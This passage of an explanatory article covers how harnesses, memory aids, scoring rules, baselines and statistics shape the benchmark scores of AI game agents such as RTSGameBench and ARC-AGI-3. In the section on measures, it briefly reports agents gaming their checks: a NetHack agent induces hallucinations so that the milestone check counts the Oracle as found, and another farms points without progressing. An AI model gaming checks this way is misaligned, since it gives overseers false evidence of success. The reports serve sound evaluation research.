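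Four equally good players would each win 25% of free-for-all games, so the best agent's 20% at the easiest level made it roughly as good as one of the built-in opponents. In the two-against-two matches, a built-in AI in the agent's place would win about half. At level 2 the best agent won 40%, and none of the others won more than 20% with the same software around them.

Gemini 3.7 Flash achieved all the best results in the table, sometimes in a tie. The other seven models included GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3 Flash, but not GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model, so the gap between people and the strongest current models may well be smaller than in these results.

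A full match draws on many abilities at once, so Kim and colleagues added five mini-games that each emphasize one. The table gives win rates at level 2.

| Mini-game | Task | Interval | Fog | Best model | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-Constrained Production | Reach income and army targets within ten minutes | 1 min | On | 83% | 100% |
| Fortified Base Assault | Scout a defended base and destroy a building inside it | 1 min | On | 57% | 100% |
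| Multi-Front Defense | Protect several buildings from staggered attacks for 30 seconds | 3 s | Off | 60% | 100% |
| Allied Team Skirmish | Fight for 30 seconds beside an ally the agent doesn't control | 3 s | Off | 40% | 80% |
| Anticipatory Wave Defense | Protect the commander from attack waves announced in advance | 3 s | Off | 43% | 80% |

Five experienced strategy players tried all the mini-games and rated how much each one required each of five abilities. They didn't know which ability a mini-game was meant to emphasize, but the intended ability got the highest average rating for every mini-game. This is better evidence than most game benchmarks offer, though it concerns what people need to win, and a model might win differently. The benchmark also includes a system that turns a written request into a new mini-game, so later users can test other abilities.

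Grok 4.6 matched or beat Gemini 3.7 Flash at every level of the first two mini-games and fell behind in the other three. Kim and colleagues suspect that Grok is at least as good at economics and scouting but worse at handling forces during a battle. That is plausible, but the two groups of mini-games also differ in fog and in the interval between decisions. Grok may, for instance, have trouble making ten consistent decisions in a row, three seconds apart. Running Multi-Front Defense with fog, or at several intervals with both models, would help separate these explanations.

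Kim and colleagues varied the interval for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Its win rate was about equally high at the two shortest intervals tested in each setting and fell at longer ones, most sharply in full matches. The intervals they chose are within the range where the win rate stayed high. But they tested this with their own agent software, which can keep acting for a while without the model. Software that can't might need more frequent decisions.

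### How much of the score belongs to the model

That software, called RTSGameAgent, is the harness that connects the model to the game. It lets the model sort its units into groups and give each group a short conditional plan. A group might advance to a meeting point, attack the enemy base once it has gathered there, and retreat if its average health falls below a threshold. The harness carries out these plans between the model's decisions, but calls the model early in an emergency, such as the loss of at least 30% of the army. It also keeps notes on the game so far to serve as memory.

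To see what each part contributed, Kim and colleagues removed them one at a time and had Gemini 3.7 Flash play level 2 duels.

| Version | Win rate | Wins in 30 games |
|---|---|---|
| Complete harness | 43% | 13 |
| Without early calls in emergencies | 33% | 10 |
| Without memory | 20% | 6 |
| Without images | 20% | 6 |
| Without conditional plans | 13% | 4 |
| Without group control | 7% | 2 |

The same model's win rate ranged from 7% to 43% depending on the software around it. The three fewer wins without early calls could easily be due to chance, and the drops to six wins are only moderately strong evidence of a real effect.

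Kim and colleagues call group control the most critical part, but removing it also disabled the conditional plans and the early calls, which both depend on groups. Removing conditional plans alone reduced the agent to four wins, and losing the groups as well made a difference of just two games. Most of the benefit may therefore come from letting units follow an "if this, then that" plan during the minute when the model is not acting. If so, part of the model's apparent tactical skill comes from the harness reacting to events, although it does so by following a plan the model wrote.

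Comparing whole harnesses gives the same picture. Kim and colleagues adapted three older StarCraft II agents to *Beyond All Reason* and ran them with three models. These are the win rates in level 1 duels:

| Harness | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Summarization, from TextStarCraft II | 17% | 3% | 0% |
| LLM-PySC2 | 43% | 13% | 7% |
| SwarmBrain | 80% | 10% | 53% |
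| RTSGameAgent | 100% | 57% | 67% |

Gemini is the best model in every row, but GPT-5.6 Terra wins more often in RTSGameAgent than Gemini does in LLM-PySC2. If two companies each published a score from their own harness, readers could easily rank the models in the wrong order. Readers also can't correct for a harness by subtracting a fixed amount, because its effect depends on the model. Moving from LLM-PySC2 to SwarmBrain raises Gemini's score by 37 points and GLM's by 46, but lowers GPT-5.6 Terra's by 3.

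The older harnesses were also tested under conditions that didn't suit them. All four ran at one scheduled decision per minute, and only RTSGameAgent had conditional plans and emergency calls to use between scheduled decisions. In the adapted Chain of Summarization agent, a script holds the army back until the twentieth minute and then sends all of it to attack. The model couldn't choose when to attack, so some of the agent's losses are little evidence of the model's judgment.

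Differences between models in the same harness can be credited to the models, at least for play through that harness, but the absolute level of play can't. All of these comparisons have a language model in charge, so they don't show how much the harness and the engine could achieve without one. A designer can measure this by replacing the model with a short fixed script that builds a standard army, puts it in one group and sends it at the enemy base. If that script won 35% of the level 2 duels, Gemini's 43% would be weak evidence of planning. If it won none, the 43% would be much more impressive.

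## Memory, notes and tools around the model

In RTSGameBench, removing the notes from the harness, the software around the model, cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's wins by more than half. When a game hides information, the harness can store much of what the model was supposed to remember, so the score partly reflects how well the harness is designed.

### What a harness can add

If a model playing the two-lane game has received three reports (left, left and right), the correct probability of "left" is 0.8. What the harness supplies on the last turn determines how much calculation the model needs to reach that figure.

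| The harness supplies | What the model has on its last turn | What is left for the model to do |
|---|---|---|
| Only the current observation | "Noise on the right" | Guess from one report |
| A window of the last two steps | "Left", then "right" | Weigh two reports that cancel out |
| Notes the model wrote earlier | "Left twice so far", if it wrote that down | Decide what is worth noting |
| Retained reasoning | Its own earlier thinking, with any estimate it made | Update the estimate |
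| Compaction, which replaces old context with a summary | Perhaps "early reports favoured left" | Use a summary that may have lost the count |
| A map or tally kept by software | "Left 2, right 1" | Pick the larger number |
| A log of past steps and the ability to run code | The whole log | Write a program that computes the belief |

With the tally, any model that can compare two numbers reaches the maximum win rate of 89.6%. The agent as a whole still uses earlier reports, but the software stores them. With notes, the model does more of the work, because it has to choose what to write down and will lose track if it chooses badly.

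The harness also determines the form of the observations. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) names raw images, symbol grids, summaries of the objects in view and lists of changes since the last move. With a list of changes, the model doesn't have to compare two screens, which is most of the difficulty in some games.

A benchmark that tests planning can give the model the full history, but one that tests memory should give it little beyond what it chose to write down. The same rule applies to old sightings under fog of war.

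### The unexplained games of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, has produced the best evidence of how much these choices matter. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes turn-based puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours. The agent has up to five keys, an undo action and cell selection, though most games offer only some of these. Nobody tells it what the objects are, what the keys do or how to win. It has to find out by experimenting, so it mainly needs to remember what it has learned about the rules.

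The games come in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games, which are easier and serve as a demonstration. The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 fully private for its competition. Scores from different sets are not directly comparable.

An agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. If a person needs $h_l$ actions for level $l$ and the agent needs $a_l$, the agent's score for that level is

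$$S_l=\left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

or 0 if it doesn't complete the level. Later levels count for more, so the score for a game with $n$ levels is

$$E=\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}$$

An agent that beats the human count can earn slightly more than 100% on a level, but its score for the game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed. The benchmark score is the average over all games. Here is an invented result for a game with five levels:

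| Level | Weight | Human actions | Agent actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 25% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | Not completed | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not reached | 0% |

The agent's score is (1 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 1) / 15, or 30.2%. If the agent forgets a rule on level 3 and spends 15 more actions rediscovering it, its score for that level drops from 100% to 44%, and its score for the game drops to 19.1%. To limit costs, the foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. At that point, completing the level would earn a level score of only about 4%.

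Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so reasoning, tool calls and running code don't lower the score. An agent can therefore write its own simulation of the game and try a hundred plans in it without penalty, which gives a large advantage to harnesses that let the model run code.

The human baseline is demanding too. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed it, so those who gave up don't affect it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten players finished one public game but only six of twelve finished another. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, so 100% is well above ordinary human play.

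### Reasoning that disappeared after every move

ARC Prize's standard harness gives the model no tools and a short prompt that tells it to win and to reply with an action. The model's whole reply carries over to the next turn, so it can leave itself notes. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any commercial model on the semi-private games, at 0.50%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays by two later models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often understood what a single action did but drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked. Sometimes they abandoned a correct hypothesis. Poor reasoning could explain this, but a model would behave in much the same way if it could no longer see why it had believed the hypothesis.

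In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games and 13.3% on its public ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty to the harness, which kept the model's past moves and the brief notes in its replies but discarded its private reasoning after every action. The model therefore had to work out the game again each turn.

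The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid takes 4,096 characters at one per cell, so the conversation could hold at most about 42 grids. A person takes about 50 actions to finish the sixth level of one public game, so even a model that played as efficiently would no longer have the start of that level in its conversation by the end.

OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, as the company does in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much output. OpenAI hasn't published scores for each change alone, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

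### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC Prize now tests some models twice on the semi-private games, the second time with a "provider adapter" that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives scores and costs at different levels of reasoning effort. The costs here are rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

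| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

In the standard harness, raising the reasoning effort from medium to max adds 24 points. With the adapter it adds almost nothing, and the model scores 96.7% even with effort set to "none", according to Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. This fits OpenAI's explanation, since a model that has to work out the game again every turn benefits more from extra thinking. But the adapter scores are so close to 100% that extra effort has little room to raise them. The gap between 98.6% at "max" and 99.9% at "high" is less than one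 game out of 55, so it isn't evidence that "high" is better.

Constantin also criticises a comparison that circulated widely at the launch, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol used the standard harness, while Astra used the adapter. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, so the newer model accounts for 54.9 points of the difference and the adapter for the other 37.2.

In results ARC Prize published on 4 December, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). With provider adapters, which give each model its provider's memory, Astra scores 100% and Argon 97.5%. Astra's lead over Argon shrinks from 20.5 points to 2.5, partly because both scores are at or near the maximum. Faisal doesn't say which task set the scores come from, though ARC Prize's policy is to keep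 public-set scores off its official leaderboard.

In the separate competition on the fully private games, entries run offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model on one graphics card. The agent keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. Frieder didn't train the model on the test games, so everything the agent learns about a game while playing is in these files or its context.

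### Harnesses for the public games

Many independent developers have built more elaborate harnesses and tested them on the public games. One common method has the model write a program that imitates the game, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 58.12% with this method in May and finished 15 of the 25 games, while GPT-5.4 scored 41.29% and finished 8.

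Schema is a more successful version of the idea. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model has therefore received three very different scores on the same 25 games:

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Help with memory and planning | Public score |
|---|---|---|
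| ARC Prize's standard harness | Past moves and brief notes, with the oldest dropped | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's harness | Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | A program of the game, checked against the history | 95.35% |

Part of Schema's lead comes from reruns. If a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues ran it again with a stronger model or setting and kept the higher score. Keeping the higher of two scores raises the average even if the stronger model or setting doesn't help. For example, an agent that scores 90 half the time and 50 otherwise averages 70 on a single run, but 80 under this rule. The rule can't explain most of the gap between 38.3% and 95.35%, but it makes Schema's score a little too high for a fair comparison with single runs.

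In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent AVO, using Claude Opus 5, scored 100% on the public games and completed all 183 levels. AVO has persistent memory and tools, and a supervisor program that can intervene when the agent stops making progress. NVIDIA first used AVO to speed up code for graphics processors, then changed only the game-specific tools and the evaluation. This is some evidence that its design isn't tailored to puzzle games.

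A perfect score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games doesn't show that a system can learn a new game. To demonstrate this, the ARC Prize Foundation released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. Builders can also study the public games while designing a harness and use what they learn, perhaps unintentionally. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, its ARC-AGI-3 scores are self-reported and come from the public games.

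Notes can also pass what one model has learned to another. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) had an agent running on GPT-5.6 write manuals for the games. Gemini 3.7 Flash read the manuals and then scored 96.42%. With the manuals, Gemini didn't have to discover the rules, so its score mostly reflects how well it follows instructions written by another model.

The prompt can also include rules of the game. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), the prompt includes the facts that the game is deterministic and that each new attempt at a level starts from the same state. A model with the standard prompt would have to use actions to discover this.

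How a harness stores the history affects the cost too. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, cites research on a harness that keeps the history in an external log and retrieves only the relevant parts. That harness used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and another specialized harness with similar scores.

### One harness for everyone, or each model's own

ARC Prize argues for a common minimal harness because a specialized one contains its designers' intelligence. It reasons that people can solve these games at the testing centre with no briefing, so a generally intelligent system should be able to solve them without software tailored to the task. Giving every model the same prompt and no tools also makes the results easier to compare.

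The ARC Prize Foundation concludes from an experiment in its *ARC-AGI-3* report that specialized harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. A team at Duke University built a harness that lets the model search its history with code. On a variant of a game called TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% either way. The Decoder describes TR87 as a known game, but it isn't one of the three games that the foundation says the researchers were targeting. If the researchers hadn't seen TR87, the harness carried over to one new game and failed on another, which would suggest uneven transfer rather than none.

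OpenAI objects that the standard harness removes memory that its models have in normal use. The company trains them to think in private messages that remain available later, and its products keep them available too. The harness deletes those messages after every move, so it tests the models under conditions they weren't trained for. The Duke result doesn't rebut this objection, because retained reasoning and compaction contain no strategy for puzzle games. The comparison with people also supports OpenAI's position, since human testers didn't forget their thoughts after each move.

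The standard harness carries over anything a model writes in its reply, so the model can record its hypotheses and its reasons for them. Every model has this opportunity, and Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% shows that a current model can do well with it. A model that keeps its thinking private and writes brief replies will do badly, which is a real weakness in a setting where only notes carry over. But the score doesn't show whether Fable leads because it understands the games better or because it takes better notes.

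With adapters, outsiders can't read the reasoning that the provider preserves, so they can't check what the model remembered or whether two providers preserve the same things. They can't fully check runs on the standard harness either, since the foundation acknowledges that a model might use tools behind the provider's interface. The foundation also expects good ideas from harnesses to move into the models, as step-by-step reasoning did when it went from a prompting technique to part of OpenAI's o1. A "standard" score from 2027 may therefore include help that counted as part of the harness in 2026.

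As OpenAI argues, 7.8% was a poor estimate of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do in its normal setting, but ARC Prize is also right that scores from different custom harnesses can't be used to rank models. Publishing both scores, as ARC Prize did for Astra, is better than choosing one, provided people use each for the right purpose.

| Result | What it is useful for | What it is weak evidence of |
|---|---|---|
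| Standard harness, semi-private games | Comparing models that must keep their own notes | Performance with the memory in a company's products |
| Provider adapter, semi-private games | Estimating how a model and its provider's memory cope with new games | How much of the credit belongs to the model |
| Custom harness, public games | Comparing harnesses that use the same model | Ability to learn an unfamiliar game |
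| Competition entry, fully private games | Comparing complete systems on limited hardware | What the strongest commercial models can do |

### Pokémon

The same problem arose earlier with Pokémon, a series of role-playing games that take a person dozens of hours. In February 2025, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet screen images, a simple memory, and functions for pressing buttons and moving around the screen. Claude won three of the eight badges in Pokémon Red. Three months later, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a nearly identical game. Gemini's harness read information directly from the game's memory, kept a map of explored areas, and provided helper agents for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles. Gemini got much further but also had much more help, so the two runs don't show which model was better.

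Newer models need less help. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed with a vision-only harness, and Claude Fable 5 has also finished that game. "Vision-only" describes the observations, though, and such a harness may still keep notes or summaries for the model.

A harness can also start empty and let the model build its own aids. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes one in which the model stores memories, writes reusable skills, creates helper agents and revises its own prompt. With this harness, the model reached early to middle milestones in Pokémon Red and Emerald about as efficiently as with a hand-made one. It still had a great deal of support, most of which it had built while playing.

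### What every result should state

To interpret a score from a game with hidden information, readers need to know the following about the harness:

- the exact model, its reasoning effort and the provider settings
- the full prompt, including any hints about rules or strategy
- the form of the observations, and anything software works out for the model, such as a map or a list of changes
- how many past steps the model can see, and whether the harness drops or summarises older ones
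- whether the model's private reasoning survives from one action to the next
- who writes the notes and files, and whether they carry over between levels, games or runs
- which tools the model can use, and whether using them counts as an action
- how many attempts the agent had, and how the researchers chose which score to keep
- which games the builders could study, and which set the score comes from
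- how many actions and tokens the agent used, and what the run cost
- the score with each memory aid switched off, which lmgame-Bench makes easy by putting perception and memory in separate modules

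## Scores, baselines and the number of runs

A benchmark has to reduce each game to a number, which always leaves out something about how the agent played. The usual choices are the game's own score, progress through the game, win rate, Elo rating and valid action rate, which is the share of an agent's actions that the game allows.

### What each measure hides

The game's own score is the easiest measure to record, but an agent can often raise it without getting closer to winning. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* that a NetHack agent can collect points indefinitely by staying on the first dungeon level and killing weak monsters as they appear. They instead rewarded their agent for revealing new parts of the map, which eventually forces it to go deeper.

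A final score also doesn't show why the game ended. *Playing With AI* (2026) tested chatbots such as Claude Opus 4.5 on the 1977 text adventure Zork, and none scored more than about 75 of the 350 points. A game ended when the model won, died or wrote "I give up", so a model with a low score may have died or given up. The paper treats 75 points as about 20% progress, which is right only if the points are spread evenly over the work needed to finish the game.

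Progress measures score an agent by how far it got. BALROG's measure for NetHack takes the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level the agent reached, and converts them into the share of human players at that point who went on to win. This ties the score to winning but assumes that the agent is as well prepared as those players were, so an agent that runs down the stairs in poor armour can score as well as a careful player.

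The check for a milestone can also go wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an experiment in which a NetHack agent had to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The software recorded a success in 40% of games, which surprised the researchers. The agent had learned to eat a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which made every monster keep changing its appearance. When a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, the software counted the Oracle as found.

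An average progress score can combine scores that mean different things. In BALROG (Paglieri et al.), 50% in BabyAI means the agent completed half its tasks and failed the rest, while 50% in Crafter means it reached half the milestones on average.

A win rate is easy to understand, but it treats all losses alike. In the chess tests of Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, a game also counts as a loss if the model runs out of its output budget or a tool takes too long. The problem is worst when the win rate reaches zero. In RTSGameBench, five models each lost all 30 of their level 2 duels, but they were far from equal at level 1:

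| Model | Wins, level 1 duels | Wins, level 2 duels |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 47% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 40% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 23% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20% | 0% |

Easier levels and measures taken during the game both help here. Kim and colleagues also recorded each player's share of resources, army strength and enemies destroyed. At level 1, Grok matched or exceeded Gemini 3.7 Flash in resources and army strength but destroyed fewer enemies, which fits Grok's weaker results in the battle mini-games.

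Elo ratings come from games between agents. If one agent's rating is $d$ points higher than another's, its expected score against that agent, counting a draw as half a win, is

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

Elo ratings only compare agents within the same pool. Kim and colleagues rated their own harness 1628 and SwarmBrain, the next best, 1562. The 66-point gap predicts that their harness would win 59% of games against SwarmBrain. In level 3 duels against the built-in opponent, people won every game and the better harness won 30%, a difference that can't be inferred from the ratings. A single rating also may not show that an agent does unusually well or badly against a particular opponent.

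The valid action rate is useful for finding formatting problems, but an agent that always waits can score 100%. The rate is a poor measure of what an agent believes about hidden parts of the game, and it depends on whether the harness lists the legal actions. Even a high rate can be too low if one invalid action forfeits the game. If 98% of an agent's actions are valid and its errors are independent, it will get through 100 actions without an error in only about 13% of games.

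### Choosing the floor and the human

Raw scores from different games use different scales, so researchers usually convert them before averaging:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

Here $R$ is the agent's raw score, $R_{\min}$ is the floor and $R_{\max}$ is the upper reference. For Atari, the floor is typically the score of an agent that presses buttons at random, and the upper reference is an average human's score. A raw score halfway between the two becomes 50%, and one above the human's becomes more than 100%.

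The low baseline and the human reference score used to scale an agent's result are both choices. Suppose an agent scores 600 points in a tower-defence game. A random agent scores 200, and an agent that does nothing scores 400 because the starting towers hold out for a while. The human reference could be a novice, an expert, or the same expert playing through the agent's interface.

| Human reference | Random agent as floor (200) | Inactive agent as floor (400) |
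|---|---|---|
| Novice (700) | 80% | 67% |
| Expert on the agent's interface (900) | 57% | 40% |
| Expert on the normal interface (1,200) | 40% | 25% |

The same 600 points can be 80% of human level when measured from a random agent's score, or 25% when measured from an inactive agent's score. The inactive agent is the fairer baseline here because the random agent loses points by wasting resources. A designer should test both and use the one that scores higher.

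Normalising scores never changes which of two agents is ahead in a single game, but it can change which is ahead on average over several games. Suppose agent X scores 800 in one game and 20 in another, while agent Y scores 500 and 60. The floor is zero in both games, and the human score in the first is 1,000. If the human in the second game is a novice who scores 100, X averages 50% and Y averages 55%. If that human is an expert who scores 400, X averages 42.5% and Y averages 32.5%. A paper should therefore publish the raw scores and both reference points for every game. Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, has published minimum and maximum scores for each game, so later papers can use the same scale.

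The right human baseline depends on the question. Novices are a sensible reference for how quickly an agent learns something unfamiliar, which is why ARC-AGI-3's efficiency score uses people playing for the first time. Trained players show how much skill can raise the score. People restricted to the agent's interface show what good decisions could achieve through it. In the invented example, the interface alone lowers the expert's score by 300 points. Testing the same people on both interfaces, in a balanced order, would separate the effect of the interface from the effect of skill.

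### Thirteen wins against six

Human results need error margins too. People won all ten duels at each level of RTSGameBench, but with so few games, their true win rate could be as low as 72%.

That figure comes from the Wilson interval, which works better than simpler formulas when there are few games or the win rate is close to 0 or 1. For a win rate $\hat p$ in $n$ games, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

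with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true win rate.

In the RTSGameBench ablation, Gemini 3.7 Flash won 13 of 30 games with memory and 6 of 30 without. For 13 wins, $\hat p$ is 0.433, the centre of the interval is 0.441 and the margin is 0.167, so the interval runs from about 27% to 61%. For 6 wins, it runs from about 10% to 37%. For no wins in 30 games, the interval reaches up to 11%, so the models with zeros in the table of duels may still be able to win.

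The intervals for 13 and 6 wins overlap between 27% and 37%. This doesn't show that memory made no difference, because both true rates would have to lie towards the unlikely ends of their intervals to be equal. In this situation, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, advise calculating an interval for the difference itself. One standard method combines the two Wilson intervals. If these run from $l_1$ to $u_1$ and from $l_2$ to $u_2$, the lower end for the difference is

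$$\hat p_1-\hat p_2-\sqrt{(\hat p_1-l_1)^2+(u_2-\hat p_2)^2}$$

and the upper end swaps the roles of the limits. The observed difference is 23 percentage points, and its interval runs from −0.2 to 44 points. A cruder textbook formula gives 0.5 to 46. Whether the interval includes zero thus depends on the formula, which is a good reason to follow Agarwal and colleagues in avoiding yes-or-no significance tests. Memory probably helped, but the benefit could be negligible or very large. With the same win rates over 120 games each, the interval would shrink to between 12 and 34 points.

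The conclusion can also depend on the confidence level. The RTSGameBench harness won 14 of 20 direct duels against SwarmBrain. Kim and colleagues' 90% interval for the win rate lies entirely above 50%, but the 95% interval runs from 48% to 85%, so it includes an even match.

In a table of 20 independent comparisons between equally good agents, there is a 64% chance that at least one 95% interval will wrongly exclude zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends correcting for this. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, so five comparisons would each need a 99% interval.

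### The same maps, from both sides

Playing more games is expensive, but a designer can often learn more from the same number by giving both agents the same maps. Here are two invented ways in which 13 wins and 6 wins could arise on 30 shared maps:

| Result on a map | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions win | 5 | 2 |
| Only the version with memory wins | 8 | 11 |
| Only the version without memory wins | 1 | 4 |
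| Neither wins | 16 | 13 |

Only the maps where the outcomes differ help tell the versions apart. In case A there are nine such maps, and the version with memory wins eight. If memory had no effect, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. In case B, the version with memory wins 11 of 15, and a split at least that uneven would happen about 12% of the time. The overall win rates are identical in both cases, so a paper that used shared maps should publish the results map by map.

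To play the same map, agents need the same random seed, the number from which the game generates its random events. Singh and colleagues use the same seeds for every model in NetHack, so all models play the same ten new games at each stage of testing. Pairing games by seed becomes less effective once the agents act differently, because the same seed may then produce different events.

In games between two agents, each pair should play every map twice, swapping sides for the second game. If the left side wins 60% of games between equal players, an agent that always starts on the left would appear better than an equally good opponent. The results of the two games on a map are probably correlated, so the analysis should treat them as one unit rather than as two independent results.

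### Runs of a trained agent

A reinforcement-learning agent's score varies with the training run as well as the test games. Training is random, so the same method can produce a good agent on one run and a poor one on the next. Playing ten thousand test games with one trained agent gives a precise score for that agent but shows very little about the method that trained it.

Agarwal and colleagues measured how much the number of runs matters on Atari 100k, in which agents get two to three hours of practice on each of 26 games. Most papers had trained each agent three or five times and published the median score across games. Agarwal and colleagues trained five methods 100 times each, then drew small samples from these runs to simulate a typical paper's results. The medians varied so much that papers could easily rank two methods in the wrong order. Estimating a median precisely took 50 to 100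 runs, and few laboratories have the computing power for that many.

They recommend three things that work with a handful of runs:

- **An interval for the overall score.** The researcher redraws the runs for each game at random, allowing repeats, recalculates the overall score, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form a bootstrap interval. With only three runs it tends to be too narrow.
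- **The interquartile mean.** This is the average of the middle half of all the scores. One spectacular game can dominate an ordinary mean, while a median stays the same even if the agent scores zero on nearly half the games. The interquartile mean is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and needs fewer runs than the median.
- **A performance profile.** This graph shows what share of runs exceeded each possible score, so readers can see whether an agent is reliable or only occasionally brilliant.

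Later guidance is mostly similar. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends bootstrap intervals by default, but says researchers should first look at the distribution of scores, because other methods can give tighter intervals when their assumptions hold. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a result from one seed "an anecdote".

Agarwal and colleagues also warn against comparing one method's best score with another's average. They found that CURL had seemed better than an older method, DER, largely because CURL's score was a maximum. When they scored both the same way, DER scored far higher than CURL.

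Keeping the best of several attempts also raises language models' scores. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% on ARC-AGI-3's public games, but 60.1% when only the best of five attempts at each game counted. A best-of score can be legitimate if the rule is fixed beforehand and applies to everyone. In its test on the card game Earthborne Rangers, Epoch AI usually gives a model ten playthroughs and takes the better of the last two. Epoch tells the model this in advance, so it can use the first eight to learn, and repeats the whole process five times.

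### Comparing a trained agent with a prompted model

Matthews and colleagues trained their NetHack agent for 40 billion steps. Fox and colleagues let a language model play five games in a row, for a total of about 24,000 actions, so the trained agent had well over a million times as much practice. The language model's training data probably included text about NetHack, but there is no way to convert a strategy guide into an equivalent number of steps of play. A table can still list each agent's practice, its outside knowledge, and the computation it used for training and play.

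The agents should also have the same actions available. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) had GPT-5 play NetHack either by pressing single keys or by calling ready-made code routines.

| GPT-5's actions | BALROG progress | Game score | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single keys | 1.78% (±0.13) | 233 | $50.41 |
| Ready-made routines | 4.64% (±0.38) | 1,279 | $6.44 |

The figures in brackets are standard errors over 32 games, so chance can't explain the difference. Comparing a trained agent that presses keys with a model that calls routines would credit the model with work that the routines do.

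Singh and colleagues offer a way to put learning and its cost on one scale. Their models play practice games, write notes and tools for later use, and then face separate test games. If the test score rises from $S_0$ to $S_T$ and learning cost $C_T$ dollars, the efficiency of learning is

$$\frac{S_T-S_0}{C_T}$$

They measured improvement per dollar up to the point where each model stopped improving much. Across chess, Go and Hex, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 percentage points per $1,000 and Claude Fable 5 gained 57, although Fable reached the highest level. The rate can exceed 100 because the models spent far less than $1,000. In NetHack, Sol's average score fell from about 570 to 420 during learning, so efficiency in one game is weak evidence of efficiency in another. The dollar figures will also change with prices, but researchers could draw the same curve for a reinforcement-learning agent.

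### Keeping practice and test apart

An agent that trains on the test can memorise it. In the original Atari benchmark, the same actions always led to the same result, so an agent could replay one good sequence of button presses without looking at the screen. SMAC's StarCraft battles had much the same weakness.

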